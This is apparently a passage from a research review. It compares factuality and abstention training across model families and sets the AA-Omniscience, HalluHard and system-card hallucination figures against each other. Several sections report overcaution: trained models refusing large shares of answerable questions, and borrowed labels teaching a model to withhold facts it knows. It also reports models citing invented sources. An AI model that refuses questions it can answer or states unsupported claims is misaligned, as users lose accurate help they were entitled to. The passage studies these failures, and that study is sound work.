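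| Model and training | Refused | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewritten answers | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, ordinary SFT | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, rewritten answers | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

The method made both models more accurate, but Qwen refused to write half of the biographies and OLMo refused about a quarter. By these figures, unsupported claims fell by 78% on Qwen and 54% on OLMo.

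The same paper includes a rare independent rerun of an older method. Lin and colleagues had raised a 70-billion-parameter model's biography score by training it on its own answers instead of human-written ones. When Becker and colleagues tried the same method on Qwen3-4B, the share of supported claims fell from 36.0% to 34.0%. The method could have failed because Qwen3-4B belongs to a different family or because it is much smaller, since a weaker model writes more false training answers.

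Transfer to new questions also differs between families. With *KARL*, Qwen2.5-7B's gains carried over better to general trivia than to biomedical questions. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, with transfer ratios of 0.35 on trivia and 0.85 on biomedical questions.

### Why one model's labels may not suit another

F-DPO could use one dataset for all seven models because its labels mark whether an answer is factually correct, and Canberra is the capital of Australia whichever model is being trained. But abstention labels depend on what a particular model knows. If Llama knows the birthday of the first mayor of Nakuru and Mistral doesn't, training Llama on Mistral's "I don't know" teaches it to withhold a fact. If only Mistral knows the birthday, training Llama on Mistral's label teaches it to guess. Abstention labels can also go out of date for a single model during training, so *KARL*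 re-estimates the model's knowledge boundary at each step from its sampled answers.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this directly. They counted a TriviaQA question as known only if a model answered it correctly ten times out of ten, and for every other question they replaced the target answer with a refusal. They then trained Llama-2-7B-chat on its own labels, on Mistral-7B's and on Baichuan2-7B's.

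| Source of the labels | Correct | Wrong | Refused, unknown | Refused, known | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.6% | 6.0% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 74.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4% | 3.3% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.9% | 1.7% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 61.9% |

The "truthful" score counts correct answers plus refusals of unknown questions. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" scored 66.9% without training, which was better than training on Baichuan's labels. The borrowed labels mainly made Llama refuse more. With all three sets of labels, Llama got 83% to 85% of the questions it answered right, about what one would expect if the model trained on its own labels had withheld some answers at random. Mistral's and Baichuan's datasets contained more refusals, and Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the test with equal numbers, so part of the damage comes from the number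 of refusals rather than which questions they covered.

Altinisik and colleagues ran a similar test with VeriFY and found the opposite error. The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions on which each model abstained. The name in brackets is the model that supplied the traces.

| Model in training | Untrained | Own traces | Same family | Another family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.7% | 28.1% | 4.3% (Gemma-2-9B) | 4.1% (Qwen2.5-3B) |
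| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 36.3% | 15.4% (Qwen2.5-7B) | 4.0% (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 29.3% | 24.7% (Qwen2.5-3B) | 0.3% (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9% | 16.0% | 16.8% (Gemma-2-2B) | 1.5% (Qwen2.5-7B) |

Training on traces from another family barely taught models to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B gave wrong answers to 32% of questions before training, 10% after training on its own traces, and 31% after training on Gemma's. Traces from a smaller model in the same family worked almost as well as a model's own, but traces from a larger one worked much less well. The paper nonetheless recommends traces from "same-family or higher-capacity" models.

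The researchers suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently inside the network, but they did not test this. An experiment by Becker and colleagues points to a simpler cause. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with the same number of refusals. The model refused to write 214 of 500 biographies when it knew all the factual claims in the training answers that weren't refusals, but only 13 when it knew half of them. Another model's correct answers inevitably include facts that the model being trained doesn't know, and these may teach it to answer even when it doesn't know. That would also explain why a larger model's traces work badly for a smaller one. The explanation fits Gemma-2-9B less well, since that model knows more of TriviaQA than Qwen2.5-7B does.

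Dong and colleagues provide a weaker case. One of their baselines, Divide-then-Align (DTA), trains retrieval-augmented models to respect the limits of their knowledge. They tested the released Llama-3 version and trained a Mistral version on the data made for Llama-3. On TriviaQA, precision was 44.0% for Llama-3 and 41.3% for Mistral, both more than 20 points below chain-of-thought prompting. Since DTA did badly even on the model its data was made for, Mistral's low score can't be attributed to the borrowed data. On NQ-Open, Llama-3 came within a point of chain of thought while Mistral fell 13 points short, which suggests a loss in transfer. But on WebQuestions, Mistral beat chain of thought by 3 points.

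### The same prompt on another model

An instruction to abstain can have very different effects on two models of similar size. *KARL* tested a prompt to abstain when uncertain, and Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 6% of Natural Questions while Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 33%. On the biomedical questions, the figures were 0.3% and 22%. Zong and colleagues saw an even wider spread with their short instruction.

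The effects of self-checking also vary between model families. Altinisik and colleagues had models, without further training, sample several answers and abstain if the answers disagreed. Gemma-3-4B abstained on 25% of TriviaQA questions and Qwen2.5-3B on 83%, which cut Qwen's correct answers from 56% to 15%. The researchers found that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often couldn't judge reliably whether their own answers agreed.

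Studies of automatically optimised prompts have tested transfer between models more systematically, but on tasks other than recalling facts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the other ten, in a task that involves judging whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) had better results with chess puzzles, where 31 of 49 transfers raised accuracy and 16 lowered it. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 on reasoning tasks, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and a few made results worse.

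Model size, as well as family, affects how well a prompt transfers. *PMPO* (2025) tuned prompts for a navigation puzzle on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A 1.5B DeepSeek model scored 77% with its own prompt and 58% with one from Qwen2.5-32B, perhaps because small models handle long instructions poorly. But Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with the 32B model's prompt (86%) than with its own (80%), even though the paper states that prompts consistently work best on the model they came from.

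How well a tuned prompt transfers may also depend on which part of it was tuned. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts on Qwen3.5-9B for sorting mixed chat messages into separate conversations, then used them with Gemma-4-12B. Tuned task instructions still helped in all but one setting, where tuning had left the prompt unchanged. Tuned message layouts mostly did worse than the starting prompt. Worked examples seem to transfer fairly well. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened them for one model at a time, and the shortened versions usually worked on other models, though one made with Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five others. That test measured whether outputs met set constraints, not whether they were true.

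### Families and sizes tested so far

The table lists the main studies. None of the studies that trained models for factuality compared model families above 14 billion parameters. The three that trained larger models used only Llama, and the prompting studies that included larger open models did not test factual recall.

| Study | Families | Parameters | What the study moved between families | Factual test |
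|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaduvula and colleagues (F-DPO) | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | 1–14B | Method, training pairs | Yes |
| Altinisik and colleagues (VeriFY) | Gemma, Qwen, Llama | 2–12B | Method, traces | Yes |
| Becker and colleagues | Qwen, OLMo | 4B, 7B | Method | Yes |
| *KARL* | Llama, Qwen | 7B, 8B | Method, instruction | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues (TruthRL) | Llama, Qwen | 7B, 8B | Method | Yes |
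| Xue and colleagues (UALIGN) | Llama, Mistral | 7B, 8B | Method | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues (FAITH) | Llama, Mistral | 7B, 8B | Method, DTA's data | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama | 7B, 13B, 70B | Labels, at 7B only | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues (FLAME) | Llama | 7B, 70B | Nothing | Yes |
| Huang, Xu and colleagues (ConfQA) | Llama | 70B | Nothing | Yes |
| Zong and colleagues (I-CALM) | GPT, Gemini, Llama | 8B, others undisclosed | Prompt | Yes |
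| *PMPO* | Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama | 0.5–32B | Tuned prompt | No |
| *No Loss, No Gain* | DeepSeek, Llama, GPT | 70B, others larger or undisclosed | Tuned prompt | No |

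## Do good scores on short questions predict accuracy in long conversations?

Most of the training studies used small open models. Developers of the largest models rarely publish comparisons of training methods, so outsiders can only test the finished models. Two public tests are useful for checking whether accuracy on short questions carries over to conversations. AA-Omniscience consists of short questions that the model may decline to answer, while HalluHard uses a conversation and checks the claims for which the model cites a source. Among the few models with published results on both, a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience has not been accompanied by a low rate on HalluHard.

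### Short questions with the option to abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct. Models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

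The main score is the net truthfulness score. The test also has a hallucination rate with an unusual denominator:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Here i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of abstentions. Correct answers aren't counted, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right.

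When the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, it can rise as a model learns more. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 28. Its rate is 12/40, or 30%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it still gives 12 wrong answers, but its rate doubles to 12/20, or 60%.

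The table combines launch results from Jackson and colleagues with the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some figures are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
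| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | v1.1 | 45–66% | 1–2% | 4% | 43–64 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the current leaderboard, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the Gemini model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but it actually gave wrong answers to 4.2% of the questions it didn't get right. Voss also reports that it got at least 45% of all questions right, so at most 2.3% of all questions got wrong answers. The table gives an upper limit of 66% because Gemini 4 Carbon isn't among the top three net scores.

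Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, Fable 5.2 scores higher. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once the penalty exceeds a threshold between about 1.2 and 3.5 points, depending on Gemini's exact accuracy.

A model with very little knowledge can also get a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question. The third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. The lowest rate on the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, was 1%, from the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B.

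### Conversations with cited claims

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions for *HalluHard*, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. This is shorter than most everyday conversations, but an early mistake can still affect later answers. Every request includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

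To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations for each subject except coding and sampled five claims from each answer. A judging system searched the web for each cited source, read the full text where it could, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as hallucinated. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers should not change over time, so the claim failed.

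For coding, the judge marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package, import or function call.

In 87.9% of cases, the judge agreed with two human annotators on whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other in 92.5%. That check used only about 120 claims, all from research questions. Differences of a few points between models could easily come from the judge's errors.

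The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of hallucinated answers for coding.

| Model | Average | Medicine | Law | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 38.2 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
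| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 83.8 | 46.9 | 87.3 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 62.5 |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 77.1 | 90.9 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 59.2 |

In law, the hallucination rate rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. In coding, the rate fell, probably because requests narrowed from "build this" to "fix this function".

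### Why the two percentages measure different things

On AA-Omniscience, abstaining lowers the hallucination rate. On HalluHard's first three subjects, an abstention isn't counted because it contains no claim to check. If a model knew 80% of the facts and guessed wrongly on all the rest, its hallucination rate would be 100% on AA-Omniscience but could be 20% on a test that counts claims.

The two benchmarks also score answers differently. A true statement attached to the wrong paper counts as correct on AA-Omniscience but as a hallucination on HalluHard. Both sets are hard by design, so neither percentage estimates how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues filtered out questions that leading models found easy, and half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

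### Whether the order of models agrees

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both tested on AA-Omniscience and HalluHard, and they rank in opposite order on the two. On AA-Omniscience, Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, against 81% for GPT-5, and a slightly better net score. On HalluHard without search, 79.5% of Haiku's output was hallucinated, compared with 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking. GPT-5 used high reasoning effort on AA-Omniscience and the default on HalluHard, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points in one direction and 15 in the other.

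Accuracy on short questions does rank these two models in the same order as HalluHard, with GPT-5 answering 39% correctly and Haiku 16%. Two models can't establish a rule, but broader results in the two papers fit this pattern. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. On HalluHard, hallucination fell steadily from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, and from Claude Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. HalluHard scores seem to depend more on how much a model knows, while AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate seems to depend more on how readily the model abstains.

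Another experiment by Fan and colleagues helps explain why caution on short questions may not help in a conversation. They gave models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, and the models abstained far more often than in the long answers. A model can reply "I don't know" to a question about one date, but a request to discuss a cancer treatment calls for many claims, and the model has enough information to start writing. Models also abstained more on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. The training text probably contains some trace of an obscure paper, enough to make a guess look plausible.

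Results differ again on a third test, *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against artificial worlds whose true state is known, so stored facts probably matter little. On its hardest settings, OpenAI's older model o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate (15.5%), just ahead of GPT-5.5 (17.1%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (17.8%). Rates also varied widely by setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning averaged 17.9%, but ranged from 0% to 50% across the 12 settings.

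### Search and extra reasoning

Developers also test their own models and publish the results in safety reports called system cards. OpenAI's two charts for GPT-5, from 2025, cover FActScore and two sets of LongFact requests. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives results without search, and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives results with it.

| Model and setting | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
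|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no search | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3, search | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-thinking, no search | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5-thinking, search | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Search helped most where the model had been least accurate without it. These answers are long, but GPT-5-thinking's rates on them are far below its 64.8% on HalluHard, so length alone can't explain the high rates on HalluHard. LongFact's questions cover topics that are well documented on the web, whereas HalluHard also includes obscure subjects and requires each claim to match its citation. A low rate in a system card is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on harder requests.

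On HalluHard, search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate by half and GPT-5.2-thinking's by less than a third, so Opus 4.5 went from the higher rate of the two to the lower. But GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in law and Opus 4.5's rate in coding rose slightly with search, by amounts that could be noise.

Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making claims match their sources. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's references that failed the first check, for invented references, from 28.1% to 6.4%. The failure rate on the second check, for whether claims match their sources, fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus 4.5's failure rate on the second check fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and that GPT-5.2 cited more research papers while Opus 4.5 cited more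 encyclopedias. Part of Opus 4.5's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

Reasoning affected the models differently. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of its claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three effort levels tested, and DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had almost the same average hallucination rate across the four subjects. With more effort, models also made more claims and cited more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong. On the short questions, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more but DeepSeek's models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training reduces abstention may therefore not hold for every model family.

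### The same question on different days

Both tests score a model at one point in time, but people use chatbots over months. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

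A benchmark score can stay stable while individual answers change, as long as about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. When Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on a sample of models, the net scores barely moved, but individual answers may still have changed, and a user who asks one question sees only the individual answer.

### What a leaderboard can reveal about training

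None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of a training method. Before the October 2026 update to AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly, and its net score of 43 implies that it answered about 24% wrongly. On the new version, Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly and 12% wrongly. Easier questions probably don't explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. But the improvement could come from a reward for abstaining, more facts in pretraining, better use of reasoning, or all of these.

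Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because they differ in size, data and every stage of training. To measure the effect of factuality training, a developer would have to train two copies of a large model, identical except for that stage, then test both on short questions and in conversations, with the same prompts and access to search.
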